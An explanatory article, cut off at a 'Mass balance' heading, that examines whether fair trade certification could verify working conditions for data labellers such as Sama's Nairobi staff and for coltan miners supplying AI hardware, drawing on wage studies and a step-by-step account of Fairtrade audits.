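# Fair trade certification and the workers behind AI: can independent labels verify conditions in data labelling and hardware supply chains?

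## What is fair trade certification, and what would it have to check in AI?

In fair trade certification, an independent body inspects farms and workplaces, mostly in poor countries, and confirms in writing that the people there trade or work on the terms of a published standard. Sellers can then put a mark on the goods, such as coffee, bananas or cocoa. The federation Fairtrade International runs the most widely used system. "Fairtrade" refers to that system, while "fair trade" refers to the wider movement, which includes other labels and some sellers with no label.

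AI companies also buy from people they never meet. Annotators in Kenya, Uganda or India label photographs so that a model can learn to recognise what is in them. Miners in eastern Congo dig ore for a metal used in the power circuits of servers. One or more companies stand between these workers and the AI developer, much as exporters and roasters stand between a coffee picker and a coffee drinker, so the certification method developed for coffee is an obvious one to try.

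### Standards, audits, certificates and labels

A standard is a published list of requirements, for instance that an employer pays at least the legal minimum wage and hires no children. In an audit, an auditor gathers and weighs evidence about how far a workplace meets those requirements. In *Conformity assessment* (2020), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for this field, the requirements have to exist before the audit starts, so that the auditor knows what to look for. A certificate is a written statement issued after someone has reviewed the evidence and decided that the workplace passes.

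The label on the packet is a trademark, and using it requires permission separate from certification. According to Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade certification*, an auditing company named FLOCERT checks producers and traders against the standards, while a brand must apply for a licence to print the FAIRTRADE Mark on finished goods. Shoppers see the mark and have to trust the auditing and licensing behind it.

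How much a claim about working conditions can be trusted depends partly on who checked it. An AI developer might buy labelled images from an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, which employs data workers and sells their work to clients. If the firm's own managers check the payslips, that is first-party checking, and ISO calls a public statement based on it a "declaration". If the developer sends its own staff to check them, that is second-party checking, because the developer has an interest in using the images. Third-party checking is done by a body that is independent of the firm and has no such interest in the images, and only this body's written confirmation counts as certification.

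An audit by an external firm may be first-party, second-party or third-party. ISO's definition depends on control and interest, and does not specify who pays. A consultant who audits a supplier on behalf of the buyer, and under the buyer's control, is doing a second-party audit, while a consultant under the supplier's control is doing a first-party one. ISO also treats impartiality, meaning freedom from bias, as separate from independence, and an auditor can have one without the other. A certificate conveys an assurance, which ISO notes carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. If a certified employer underpays a worker, she has only the claims that the law or her contract already gave her.

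### Where the label came from

Before 1988, shoppers had to go to small specialty shops to find fairly traded coffee, according to Fairtrade Canada's *Our history*. Frans van der Hoff, a Dutch missionary who worked with smallholder coffee farmers in Mexico, and Nico Roozen, a Dutch economist, wanted to reach people who didn't shop there. In 1988 they launched the Max Havelaar label in the Netherlands with the development agency Solidaridad. Fairtrade International's *Celebrating 25 Years of Fairtrade Labelling* traces the name to a fictional character who opposed the exploitation of coffee pickers in Indonesia.

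The label was meant to help small farmers, who got too little for their crop and had too few shops willing to pay more. Any company could now sell fair trade coffee if it bought on the right terms, as WFTO-Europe, a European association of fair trade organisations, explains, and within a year coffee with the label had almost three percent of the market. But by the start of 1989, 65% of Dutch consumers knew the label, according to the Dutch history site Canon van Nederland.

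Other countries copied it, and in 1997 seventeen national groups founded an organisation, now called Fairtrade International, to write uniform standards and set minimum prices. In 2003 it moved auditing into a separate company, its subsidiary FLOCERT. The American member, Fair Trade USA, left at the end of 2011. It wanted to certify coffee from large estates with hired workers, while Fairtrade kept its coffee label for smallholders in cooperatives. The two have run separate labels since.

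That quarrel matters for AI because annotators and factory workers sell their time rather than a crop. Max Havelaar began as a way to help farmers who sell their own crops, and a better price per kilo helps them directly. A higher price for the product helps annotators and factory workers only if their employer passes it on.

For hired workers, the usual standard is a living wage, which is pay for a normal working week that covers a basic but decent life for a worker and dependants. To estimate it, researchers add up the cost of food, housing and other essentials for a typical local family, include a small margin for emergencies, and divide by the number of full-time earners such a family has. For example, if a typical family needs $900 a month and has on average one and a half full-time earners, the living wage is $600 a month after tax. A worker who reaches $600 only by working every Sunday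 on top of a normal week does not earn a living wage, so an auditor needs reliable records of hours as well as pay.

A legal minimum wage differs from a living wage because a government sets it and may set it well below what a family needs. Sama, an outsourcing firm in Nairobi, worked for Meta and OpenAI. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, cites a study that put pay at Sama's delivery centre at about $301 a month with benefits, roughly two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum. That may have been generous compared with many jobs in Nairobi, but to tell whether it was a living wage, we would need to compare it with a family's living costs there.

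### A quality that the buyer cannot see

A coffee drinker cannot tell from the taste how much the picker was paid. Economists use the term "credence quality" for a quality that buyers cannot check even after using the product, and working conditions are close to a pure example.

The same is true of labelled data. A client can measure the accuracy of the labels, for example by including images to which it already knows the answers. But a rectangle around a pedestrian is stored as the same four numbers whether the annotator earned a living wage or half of one. Similarly, electrical tests on a server component don't reveal who dug the ore.

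This hurts the better employer. If two outsourcing firms deliver equally accurate files and one pays its staff twice as much, the client sees only that one quote is higher. The firm that pays well can say its conditions are better, but its rival can say the same, whether or not it is true. A certificate is supposed to make the difference visible so that the good employer can charge for it. For that to work, some buyers have to care enough to pay more, and the certificate has to be harder for a bad employer to get than for a good one. If both can pass the audit equally easily, the buyer has paid for an audit that doesn't help tell them apart.

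### From Meta to an annotator in Nairobi

The labelling of footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses is an unusually well-documented example of the first supply chain. The glasses can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at, using models that learn from examples labelled by people. Meta ordered such labels from Sama. According to Vota, Sama had worked for Meta since 2017, with about 1,500 staff on the original data-labelling job. Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments* describes how Sama's annotators drew bounding boxes (rectangles around objects). Techweez (2026) reports that they also reviewed recorded conversations and tagged data so that AI systems could learn to understand speech.

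On paper, Sama employed the annotators, and Meta was Sama's customer under a commercial agreement that Meta could end. When Meta ended the engagement, it was Sama that issued the redundancy notices, under Section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

Another developer's order might instead go to people working at home. Many annotators work this way through online platforms, typically as self-employed contractors who click to accept the terms and are paid per task. They have no fixed hours and often no right to notice or sick pay. The client cannot tell from the finished file which arrangement produced it.

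For workers reviewing footage from the glasses, conditions also included what they had to watch, which a coffee standard would not need to cover. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers published interviews with Sama's workers, who described footage of people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* adds that the job required them to view and describe whatever the cameras had recorded. Meta replied, in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline, that it had paused the work while it looked into the claims and that users give clear consent to human review. The wearer's consent does little for the annotator who has to watch. A standard for data work would need to cover what workers see on screen, which an office visit would not reveal.

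### From a pit at Rubaya to a server

Manufacturers use tantalum, a metal extracted from coltan ore, in capacitors, which are small components that store charge and steady the flow of power. AI servers need a lot of power in a small space. *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (allAfrica, 2026), a statement by the London campaign group Global Witness, cites industry reports that attribute rising demand for these capacitors partly to AI servers and other data-centre hardware.

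About 15% of the world's coltan comes from mines around Rubaya, in the Congolese province of North Kivu. M23, an armed group backed by Rwanda's military, had seized the mines by April 2024. Global Witness spent a year tracing the ore from Rubaya. The table follows the route in its account, which appears in allAfrica's *Who Buys Rwanda's Smuggled Coltan?* (2026). The terms of work in the table are those usual in each trade.

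| Step | Who works there, and on what terms | What happens to the ore and its papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pit at Rubaya | Artisanal miners (individuals or small groups with little machinery), mostly without a written contract; they live off a share of the ore or its price | M23 controls the mines |
| Road to Goma and the Rwandan border | Traders and drivers on their own account, dealing in cash | Traders have to prove to M23 fighters at checkpoints that they have paid its "taxes", then smuggle the ore into Rwanda |
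| Exporter in Kigali | Waged staff of trading companies | Congolese ore often ends up in the same cargo as Rwandan ore; much of it seems to leave with papers that give Rwanda as its origin |
| Smelter, usually in China, sometimes in Kazakhstan | Waged industrial workers | Ore becomes refined tantalum |
| Capacitor maker, then server assembler | Factory workers, on direct or agency contracts | The maker sells a finished part, which bears no mark of any mine |

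The people at the top of that table face by far the worst conditions. Some miners told Global Witness that M23 beats those who defy its orders. allAfrica reported that a landslide at one of the Rubaya mines killed more than 200 people early in 2026. A certificate for the factory at the bottom could be accurate without covering any of these dangers.

The evidence linking conflict coltan to AI is decent for the early part of the route and weaker for the end. Global Witness interviewed smugglers, who named at least five of Rwanda's seven biggest coltan exporters as buyers, and United Nations experts estimate that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes a month across the border. Global Witness also lists Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the brands that conflict coltan "may" have reached without their knowledge. That is a reasonable inference from which smelters supply which manufacturers, but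 it doesn't trace the coltan in a particular server back to a particular pit. A certifier would face the same difficulty.

### Who, how, and for how long

An auditor of data labelling or hardware supply chains would first have to establish who did the work. At an office like Sama's, the auditor can start with the payroll. A home annotator has an account, but someone else, such as a cousin, may be using it. For tantalum, the auditor can no longer tell who mined the ore once a trader has mixed sacks from different sources.

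The auditor would then have to check working conditions, including how pay compares with a living wage, hours, safety, what people have to look at, and whether they can complain or leave. These checks depend on documents that the employer wrote and on interviews with workers who may fear for their jobs or, at Rubaya, for their lives. Conditions also differ in kind for an employee, a contractor and a miner with no employer, so one standard could hardly require payslips for all of them.

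An audit's findings may no longer hold after the auditor has left. ISO uses "verification" for claims about past events and "validation" for the plausibility of claims about the future. An audit of last year's wages is verification, but the buyer wants to rely on the certificate for next year's order. Repeat visits narrow that gap. Fairtrade International has FLOCERT renew producers' certificates every three years, with up to two audits in between and unannounced ones where it sees extra risk. But the average annotator at Sama's delivery centre had been there 25 months in 2020, Vota notes, so many of the workers an auditor interviewed would have left before the renewal.

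The employer may also close after an audit. Suppose an auditor had inspected Sama in January 2026 and found good contracts and wages paid on time. The Swedish newspapers published their reporting in February, and on April 16 Sama announced redundancies for 1,108 people. Techweez says most of their jobs existed to serve Meta's contract. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports, from a letter to creditors, that by November the company was winding down and selling its assets. The January audit could still have been accurate. Meta made the decision that ended those jobs, and an auditor applying a standard for outsourcing firms would have had no reason to examine Meta.

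## Do exports from poor countries benefit the workers who produce them?

When Sama's annotators labelled data for Meta, they produced an export just as coffee pickers do, because a buyer abroad paid for work done in Kenya. Most supporters of certification accept that this kind of trade brings money into poor countries, but doubt that enough of it reaches the workers. Several research teams have tested whether workers benefit by randomly assigning export orders or jobs, and the results differ a lot from place to place.

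### The argument for certification

Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Owners, intermediaries, officials and foreign buyers can capture most of what a country earns from its exports.
2. Where many people want work and unions are weak, employers can fill their vacancies without raising wages, even when exports are booming.
3. So more trade, by itself, does not reliably help the poorest workers.
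4. So someone independent must check that those workers get a share.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical, and they could be true of one industry and false of another. Step 3 is a fairly modest conclusion from them, since trade could help most workers and still not do so reliably. Researchers can also test it directly by looking at what happens to people who get export work.

Step 4 doesn't follow. If an auditor confirms that a labeller earns $1.40 an hour, she will probably still earn $1.40 next month. The audit helps her only if the standard requires higher pay and her employer loses something by refusing. So the argument also needs the premise that checking changes pay. That premise is empirical too, and Fairtrade's record with hired workers can help test it. Someone could also accept the first three steps and prefer a different remedy, such as stronger unions or a higher legal minimum wage.

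### Rug makers in Egypt

Firms that export usually do better than firms that don't, but this is weak evidence that exporting helps them, because better firms are more likely to find foreign customers. Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman avoided this problem in *Exporting and Firm Performance* (2017) by running an experiment in Fowa, an Egyptian town with many small rug workshops. They randomly selected 74 of 219 workshops. A local intermediary, Hamis Carpets, offered each of the 74 an export order for 110 square metres of rugs, about eleven weeks' work, and placed further orders with those that delivered on time and to standard. It bought nothing from the other 145 during the study.

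The workshops with the export offer reported profits 16–26% higher than the others, even though only about six in ten took it up. The owners worked slightly longer hours, but their profit per hour also rose, by about 20% on the simplest measure. They wove roughly a quarter less and got 43% more per square metre, because foreign buyers wanted finer rugs that took longer to make. They also became better weavers. At the end, the researchers had everyone make an identical rug on the same loom, and those with the export offer made better rugs in the same time.

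This is good evidence against a strong version of step 1. Hamis, the intermediary, added a 33% markup on export orders after paying for materials, and the makers were still much better off. But the average workshop had only 1.09 people in it, including the owner. The person who received the higher price was nearly always the weaver, so the researchers had very few wages to examine and could learn little about whether owners pass the money on to their staff. The rug makers are much more like the smallholders for whom the Max Havelaar label was created than like annotators.

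It also took Hamis and an American charity, Aid to Artisans, more than two years to secure steady orders, and they did so for only one of the town's four types of rug.

### Factory jobs in Ethiopia

An experiment in Ethiopia comes closer to answering this question for hired workers. Between 2010 and 2013, Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon worked with five firms that made clothing, shoes and drinks or grew flowers and vegetables. Four of the five were export-oriented. The firms had more suitable applicants than vacancies, so the researchers could choose among them by lottery. Of 947 applicants, 304 got a job offer, 285 got a grant of about $300 with some business training, and 358 got neither. Four in five applicants were women, and the average age was 22.

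The setting matches step 2 quite well. People queued for these jobs, and the firms could set wages without any legal minimum or union agreement.

Blattman and Dercon reported in *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health* that the job offer had made no difference to income or employment after a year. Factory jobs had steadier hours than other work, but wages were low and conditions risky, and most people quit within months. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Pros and cons of factory work, in new study from Ethiopia* adds that reports of serious health problems rose by one percentage point for every month a person worked in an industrial job. The grant raised earnings by 33%.

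*Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2020) found no effect of either the job offer or the grant on earnings by the fifth year, and the harm to health had also disappeared. Only one in six people still worked in a factory, even among those who had won the job offer.

That result is disappointing for anyone who expects factory jobs to lead to better ones. It doesn't suggest simple exploitation either, since the workers were free to leave and did. They seem to have used the factory jobs as a stopgap until they found something better. Blattman and his co-authors concluded that these were average to low-quality jobs in a labour market that was working normally.

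A second Ethiopian experiment had a different result for income. In *Short-Run Welfare Impacts of Factory Jobs*, researchers helped young women apply for and start work at three factories, and followed 827 applicants. Monthly income rose by nearly 30% in the group that got help. But health got worse, as in the first experiment, and the applicants came to think less of factory work. I would put more weight on the health finding than on either income finding, because both teams found it and because factory inspectors can look for hazards such as chemicals.

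Neither experiment can measure what exports did for Ethiopia as a whole. Both compare people who got an offer or help with similar people who didn't. If new export factories push up wages across a town, both groups gain, and that gain doesn't show up in the comparison. Ethiopia's economy grew by roughly 10% a year from 2006 to 2016, and some of that growth surely reached people who never worked in a factory.

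### Compared with what?

Defenders of free trade would say that the wage in an export job should be judged against the other work on offer. Blattman and Dercon's *More Sweatshops for Africa?* (2012) describes this as the view that industrial jobs bring steady wages and higher incomes than unproductive farming or self-employment. The economist Joan Robinson made the point more bleakly, saying that exploitation by capitalists might be miserable but still better than the alternative. In their working paper, Blattman and Dercon (2012) treated her remark as a hypothesis that still needed a rigorous test.

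Free traders also respond to step 2, arguing that if wages are low because too many people are chasing too few jobs, more export orders should raise wages by creating jobs. China and Vietnam are the usual examples. Factory wages there rose steeply as export industries absorbed people from the countryside, although both countries made many other changes at the same time. On this view, a demanding label could even harm workers in poor countries if it made employing them so expensive that buyers went elsewhere.

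For data work, some unusually good evidence supports the reply. David Atkin, who had worked on the Egyptian study, and two colleagues ran a randomised trial of Sama's programme in Nairobi (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*). Of 1,115 young people who had applied for Sama's ten-day course in digital skills, they assigned 281 to a control group that got nothing, 286 to the course alone, and 548 to the course plus a referral for a job at Sama. The referral did not guarantee a job, and only about half of that group ever worked there.

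Two and a half years after enrolment, the referral group earned 37% more than the control group, and its unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Women gained more than men, with earnings 60% higher compared with 26%. The course alone produced no significant gain, and after 16 months the people who had taken it were earning slightly less than those who hadn't, perhaps because they were waiting for digital jobs. The benefit therefore came from the jobs, which existed because foreign clients were placing orders.

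The referral group also worked 22% more hours, so the 37% rise in earnings amounts to a rise of only about 12% in average earnings per hour. Most of the gain came from having more work, and the rest from better hourly pay. This fits the free-trade reply rather well, since for many of these young people the alternative to Sama was no job.

Still, the Sama trial doesn't isolate the effect of trade. Sama was set up to hire poor young people, and according to Vota, it told a 2017 meeting that donors had heavily subsidised it for eight years. An ordinary outsourcing firm might pay less. The International Growth Centre's *Matching digital service export jobs in Kenya* describes a trial that could help show how workers fare at other firms, in which a large recruitment agency randomises which applicants appear on the shortlists it sends to digital export firms. The Sama trial also followed people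 who mostly joined and left one at a time. Vota says nobody measured what happens when 1,108 people with the same skills lose their jobs together, as they did in April 2026.

Free traders compare a worker's wage with what the worker would otherwise earn, while certifiers compare it with a living wage. Both can be right, because a job can pay more than the worker's alternatives and still pay less than a living wage.

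### Where OpenAI's $12.50 went

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, to have descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence labelled so that it could build a filter for toxic text. About three dozen workers in Kenya did the labelling. For *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) obtained internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. The shares in this table come from dividing his figures.

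| | US dollars per hour | Share of OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payment to Sama | 12.50 | 100% |
| Junior labeller, lowest take-home pay | 1.32 | 11% |
| Junior labeller who beat every target | 1.44 | 12% |
| Quality analyst who met every target | up to 2.00 | 16% |
| Sama's own account of take-home pay | 1.46 to 3.74 | 12–30% |

Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month, plus a bonus of around $70 because the material was explicit. Sama would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74.

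Sama explained the gap by saying that the $12.50 had to cover all costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labellers and the quality analysts and team leaders who worked with them. This is a fair but partial explanation. The table compares a price before any costs with pay after tax, which makes the gap look bigger than it was.

We can roughly estimate how much the explanation covers using made-up but plausible staffing. Suppose OpenAI paid only for the labellers' hours, and every ten labellers needed two analysts and a team leader. Ten labellers would bring in $125 an hour. If they took home $1.40 each, the analysts $2 each and the leader $3.74, all thirteen would take home about $22 between them, or 17% of the fee. Doubling that to allow generously for tax, pensions, health care and meals would bring staff costs to 35%, leaving about $80 of the $125 for offices,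 computers, counselling, management, sales and profit.

So most of the money probably did not reach the workers in any form, and supervisors' salaries don't come close to explaining why. This only partly supports step 1, because a young firm with managers in San Francisco and an office in Nairobi may have spent much of the money on overheads rather than keeping it as profit.

Whether the pay was low for Nairobi depends on which wage it is compared with. BigDATAwire quotes Sama's defence that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double Kenya's minimum wage and well above a living wage. Perrigo notes that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than the junior labellers took home. Both comparisons may be accurate, because Kenya sets different minimum wages for different jobs. An auditor who checked only for "the minimum wage" could pass or fail the same payslip,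 depending on which rate applied to a data labeller.

An auditor would also have had trouble seeing the gap between what the client paid and what workers received, because that takes both the commercial contract and the payslips. Perrigo had both. An inspector checking wages at an outsourcing firm has an obvious reason to ask for the payslips but much less reason to ask for the contract, which the firm and its client may well regard as secret. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

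Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI had asked it to collect sexual and violent images, some of them illegal, for a separate project. According to Vota, most of the labellers then moved to lower-paid work at Sama and others lost their jobs. Some of the labellers had described the work as traumatic, but they were financially worse off without it.

Reported pay since then has varied widely. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) describes a Venezuelan woman in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents a task across five labelling platforms. It also reports on two subsidiaries of the American company Scale AI. Remotasks paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours, while Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in fields such as biology. Scale AI replied that its hourly rates match or beat the minimum wage in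 every country where it operates. That is hard to reconcile with one cent for hours of work, and checking it would require records of both time and payment. In Kenya, Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) found that data workers were still underpaid and were organising through the Data Labelers Association.

The gap between one cent and $50 is relevant to step 2. Clients need both kinds of work, but far more people can outline a pedestrian than can correct a model's answers about biology, so those who do the outlining have little bargaining power. None of these later figures comes with the price the client paid, so we can't tell whether labellers now get a bigger or smaller share than under the OpenAI contract.

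### What reaches a miner

An artisanal miner's income at Rubaya depends on how much ore his crew digs, what a trader pays for it near the pit, and how the crew splits the money with whoever controls or finances the pit. He therefore has no hourly rate to compare with a client's price.

In a hypothetical example, a crew of eight miners digs 20 kilos of coltan in a week and sells it for $20 a kilo, or $400 in total. The pit's owner keeps half, so each miner gets $25. If an exporter later sells the ore for $50 a kilo, or $1,000 in total, the miners' combined share of the export price is 20%. If they dig only 10 kilos the next week, at the same prices, their share is still 20%, but each miner gets $12.50.

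A worker's share of the price is therefore a poor guide to how well he lives. Judging by Hamis's markup, the Egyptian weavers kept most of what their export rugs earned after materials, yet they made well under a dollar an hour. Sama's labellers took home about a ninth of the client's price but earned more than the weavers. A standard that guaranteed miners a fixed percentage of the export price could leave them destitute in a bad week. If it guaranteed them a living income instead, someone would have to make up the difference when they found little ore.

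A higher world price may not reach the miner either. He usually can't measure how much tantalum his ore contains, so he depends on the trader's word. If he has borrowed from that trader for food or tools, he may have to sell to him whatever the offer. The trader can also recover the "taxes" he pays at M23's checkpoints by paying less for ore at the pit, and a miner with no safe way to take his ore elsewhere has to accept the lower price.

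## How does a Fairtrade audit work, step by step?

Fairtrade tries to help hired workers by having an auditor inspect their workplace and having buyers pay extra for what it sells with the label. This section uses an imaginary banana plantation in Nicaragua, with 250 workers and its own packing station, as an example of both. FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance* (2026) contains the inspection rules in force since 1 July 2026.

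### Eligibility and application

The plantation has to qualify by product, country and type of organisation. FLOCERT can certify only products that appear in Fairtrade International's product standards and its table of prices and Premiums. These include bananas, cut flowers and sports balls. FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Certification Fees* (2026) classifies a factory that makes sports balls as a plantation. Clothing factories come under a separate Textile Standard. A firm that labels images could not apply until Fairtrade International wrote a standard for data work and set a Premium for it.

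An eligible product can also be closed to new applicants. Fairtrade International stopped admitting new fresh-banana producers in April 2024, for an initial two years, according to an earlier edition of FLOCERT's *Fairtrade Assurance*. The July 2026 rules on who can apply no longer mention the closure. But from January 2027, Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Standard for Fruits & Vegetables* (2026) requires a banana company to show two years of business records and a letter of intent from at least one buyer.

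To apply, the plantation fills in a questionnaire, signs a contract and pays a non-refundable €612. Someone there has to complete an online course, and the first year's certification fee is due before the first audit.

### The visit

The first audit must include a visit to the plantation, though the auditor may read documents remotely beforehand. A full audit usually takes several days, according to Fairtrade International.

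The plantation agrees on a date with the auditor, who must send a letter at least two weeks before the visit listing what the audit will cover and which documents to prepare. Managers can also look up the checklist online. Advance notice helps them gather records such as payroll files, but it also gives dishonest companies time to hide problems.

Much of the visit is a social audit, an inspection of pay, hours, safety and the treatment of workers through documents, site visits and interviews. Under FLOCERT's rules, the auditor holds an opening meeting, walks through the fields and the packing station, reads the personnel records and cross-checks some contracts and invoices.

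The auditor also interviews a representative sample of workers, alone and in groups of up to 25, with no manager present. Women have a separate session. Short conversations in the packing station also count as interviews. The auditor is supposed to ask about pay and overtime in a way that prevents managers from working out who said what, and to check each claim with several people. These precautions are sensible, but audits with similar ones have missed serious abuse, and managers can often see which workers are interviewed.

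The audit is weaker when the auditor and workers don't share a language. FLOCERT works in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and German, so a Nicaraguan banana worker can probably speak to the auditor directly. On a Kenyan flower farm where some workers speak only Swahili, the company has to arrange interpreters, who may be other workers. The auditor chooses from several and must stop the audit if none is satisfactory.

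At the closing meeting, the auditor presents every breach of the standard they found, and the company signs the list. Fairtrade International's *Fairtrade Standard for Hired Labour* (2024) added a requirement that companies invite workers' representatives to the opening and closing meetings and share the results with the whole workforce. This is a useful check because workers can see whether the auditor missed something they know about.

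### From findings to a certificate

FLOCERT marks most criteria from 1 to 5, and 3 is a pass. The plantation has to pass every core criterion, along with a few "major" ones such as the ban on child labour. For "development" criteria, it needs only an average of 3, so it could score 1 on support for childcare and make up for it with a 5 on training for women. The first audit covers only the criteria that apply from the outset, and the childcare criterion applies from year six.

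If the auditor finds breaches, the plantation has to propose corrective measures, and FLOCERT can reject any of them. Auditors often call the measures and their deadlines a corrective action plan, which lists the changes a company must make to obtain or keep its certificate. The maximum times for a producer are as follows.

| Step after the visit | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Auditor sends the report to FLOCERT | 14 days |
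| Evaluator at FLOCERT confirms, changes or deletes the findings and asks for corrective measures | 2 months |
| Plantation proposes measures, if it did not do so at the closing meeting | 1 month |
| Evaluator assesses the proposals and asks for evidence or a second visit | 14 days |
| Plantation sends evidence that it has made the changes | 4 months |
| Evaluator assesses the evidence | 1 month |
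| Certifier, who took no part in the evaluation, makes the decision | 14 days |

That adds up to a little over nine months. The measures have to repair the harm as well as stop it. If the plantation has paid less than the minimum wage for six months, it must raise the wage and pay the six months' arrears. It should reinstate anyone it dismissed unjustly. If the same breach recurs at a later audit, the company cannot simply propose the same remedy.

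The plantation can start selling before this process ends, because FLOCERT may give it a nine-month permission to trade once it has no outstanding breach of a major criterion. Some Fairtrade bananas may therefore come from a plantation that is still correcting lesser breaches.

### Later audits, with and without notice

The certificate is valid for four years, but the renewal audit takes place in the third, which leaves some time to correct faults before the certificate expires. In between, FLOCERT carries out up to two "confirmation" audits, or none, depending on the plantation's record, the amount of Premium it receives and how it is organised.

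A confirmation audit may be unannounced, although in exceptional cases FLOCERT can email the plantation at short notice to make sure someone is there. If managers refuse access, FLOCERT can suspend the certificate immediately. An unannounced auditor is more likely to see an ordinary working day, but concentrates on selected parts of the standard. Managers can prepare for the most thorough audits, those that grant or renew a certificate, because these are always announced.

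Workers, unions and outsiders can send FLOCERT an allegation at any time. Fairtrade International says that FLOCERT protects their anonymity and may respond with an unannounced audit.

### Suspension, decertification and appeal

A suspended plantation can go on selling Fairtrade bananas for a while. Under FLOCERT's usual terms, it has to honour contracts it has already signed, and it may sign new ones with recent buyers for up to half of the previous year's volume, but it may not take on new buyers. If it fails to correct the fault within the time allowed, FLOCERT withdraws the certificate and all Fairtrade sales have to stop, including those under existing contracts. FLOCERT can also decertify a plantation straight away, for example when the same breach would lead to a second suspension.

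FLOCERT can fine a plantation of this size €1,500 for selling another farm's fruit as Fairtrade, but its list of finable offences does not include underpaying or mistreating workers. For those, it relies on back pay and the threat of losing the certificate.

When a plantation loses its certificate, its workers also lose future Premium payments, although they keep any money left in the Premium account. An auditor who finds abuse may therefore have to choose between accepting a slow fix and cutting off income to the workers who were abused. This probably explains why FLOCERT gives companies so much time to correct problems.

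The company can appeal to FLOCERT's Appeals Committee against a decision. The committee is an internal body, and FLOCERT describes it as neither an arbitrator nor anything like a court. Workers who think their employer should not have been certified cannot appeal, but they can submit an allegation.

### Wages and unions

An auditor can only check what the standard requires. In its summary of the Hired Labour standard, Fairtrade International says wages must at least match the regional average or the legal minimum. Workers have the right to join an independent union and bargain collectively. Fairtrade International considers independent, democratic unions the best way to secure workers' rights.

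From the third year, the standard requires the company to record why each worker's contract ended and whether that person belonged to a union or was an elected representative. An auditor can then see whether union members lose their jobs unusually often, without having to find someone willing to say so.

Banana companies must also pay at least a "base wage", set at 70% of the local living wage less an allowance for benefits in kind. Fairtrade International (2025) updated this requirement with new wage figures in November 2025. If the living wage on our plantation were $300 a month, the base wage would be $210 before subtracting the allowance. A certified plantation could therefore pay a worker $90 a month less than a living wage and still comply.

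### The Minimum Price and the Premium

The Fairtrade Minimum Price is the lowest price a buyer may pay the plantation, and is meant to cover average production costs. Fairtrade International's *Living Wage Reference Prices for Conventional and Organic Bananas* lists a 2026 minimum of $7.70 for a standard 18.14-kilo box of Nicaraguan bananas, handed over at the plantation. If the market price is $7, the buyer still pays $7.70, but when the market price is above the minimum, the buyer pays the market price. The money goes to the company in both cases.

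The Fairtrade Premium is a sum paid on top of the price, and farmers or workers decide together how to spend it. The buyer owes it whether the market price or the Fairtrade minimum price applies (Fairtrade International, 2025). The money goes into a separate bank account, and withdrawals require the signatures of both a workers' representative and a manager.

Workers elect most members of a Premium Committee. Each year the committee draws up a spending plan, and an assembly of all workers votes on it. Managers sit on the committee as non-voting advisers, but they can block spending that is illegal or fraudulent, or that would demonstrably harm the company. The company may not use the Premium for things it must already provide, such as safety equipment, or for the costs of complying with the standard.

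The Premium was designed mainly for shared projects, and workers can normally take only up to 20% of it in cash. Fairtrade International doesn't want employers to use it as a substitute for wages, which would weaken unions when they negotiate. For bananas, while the lowest-paid workers earn less than a living wage, up to 30% of the Premium must go in cash to everyone below that level. Workers can also vote to take the usual 20%.

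### What the plantation pays and what workers get

In the 2026 price list, the 30% cash share for Nicaragua is 30 cents a box, so the whole Premium is $1 a box. Suppose our plantation grows 500,000 boxes a year and sells 100,000 of them as Fairtrade. Suppose all 250 workers earn well below a living wage and work the same hours.

| | Total | Per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Plantation pays FLOCERT in the first year (€612 application, €2,593 for 101–500 workers, €217 for the packing station) | €3,422 | €13.69 |
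| Plantation pays FLOCERT in each later year | €2,810 | €11.24 |
| Buyers pay in Premium each year | $100,000 | $400 |
| Cash to workers below a living wage (30%) | $30,000 | $120 |
| Further cash, if the workers vote for it (20%) | $20,000 | $80 |
| Left for shared projects | $50,000–70,000 | $200–280 |

The fee covers regular audits, but a follow-up visit to check on corrections costs €406 a day plus travel expenses, and FLOCERT also bills for days spent travelling and writing the report. Certification is still cheap for a company of this size, at about three euro cents per Fairtrade box. Raising wages to meet the standard could cost far more.

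The guaranteed cash comes to $10 a month for the workers, which would close only a ninth of the $90 gap between the base wage and the living wage in the earlier example. It would rise to $50 a month if buyers took the whole crop on Fairtrade terms. If they took none, the workers would get nothing and the plantation would still owe the fee. The workers' cash therefore depends heavily on sales, which the auditor cannot influence.

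Fairtrade International's figures suggest that the payments fall short of a living wage even when sales are good. Its living wage reference price for a Nicaraguan box is $8.15, which is 45 cents above the Minimum Price. The cash share of the Premium covers 30 cents of that gap, leaving 15 cents uncovered.

### Mass balance

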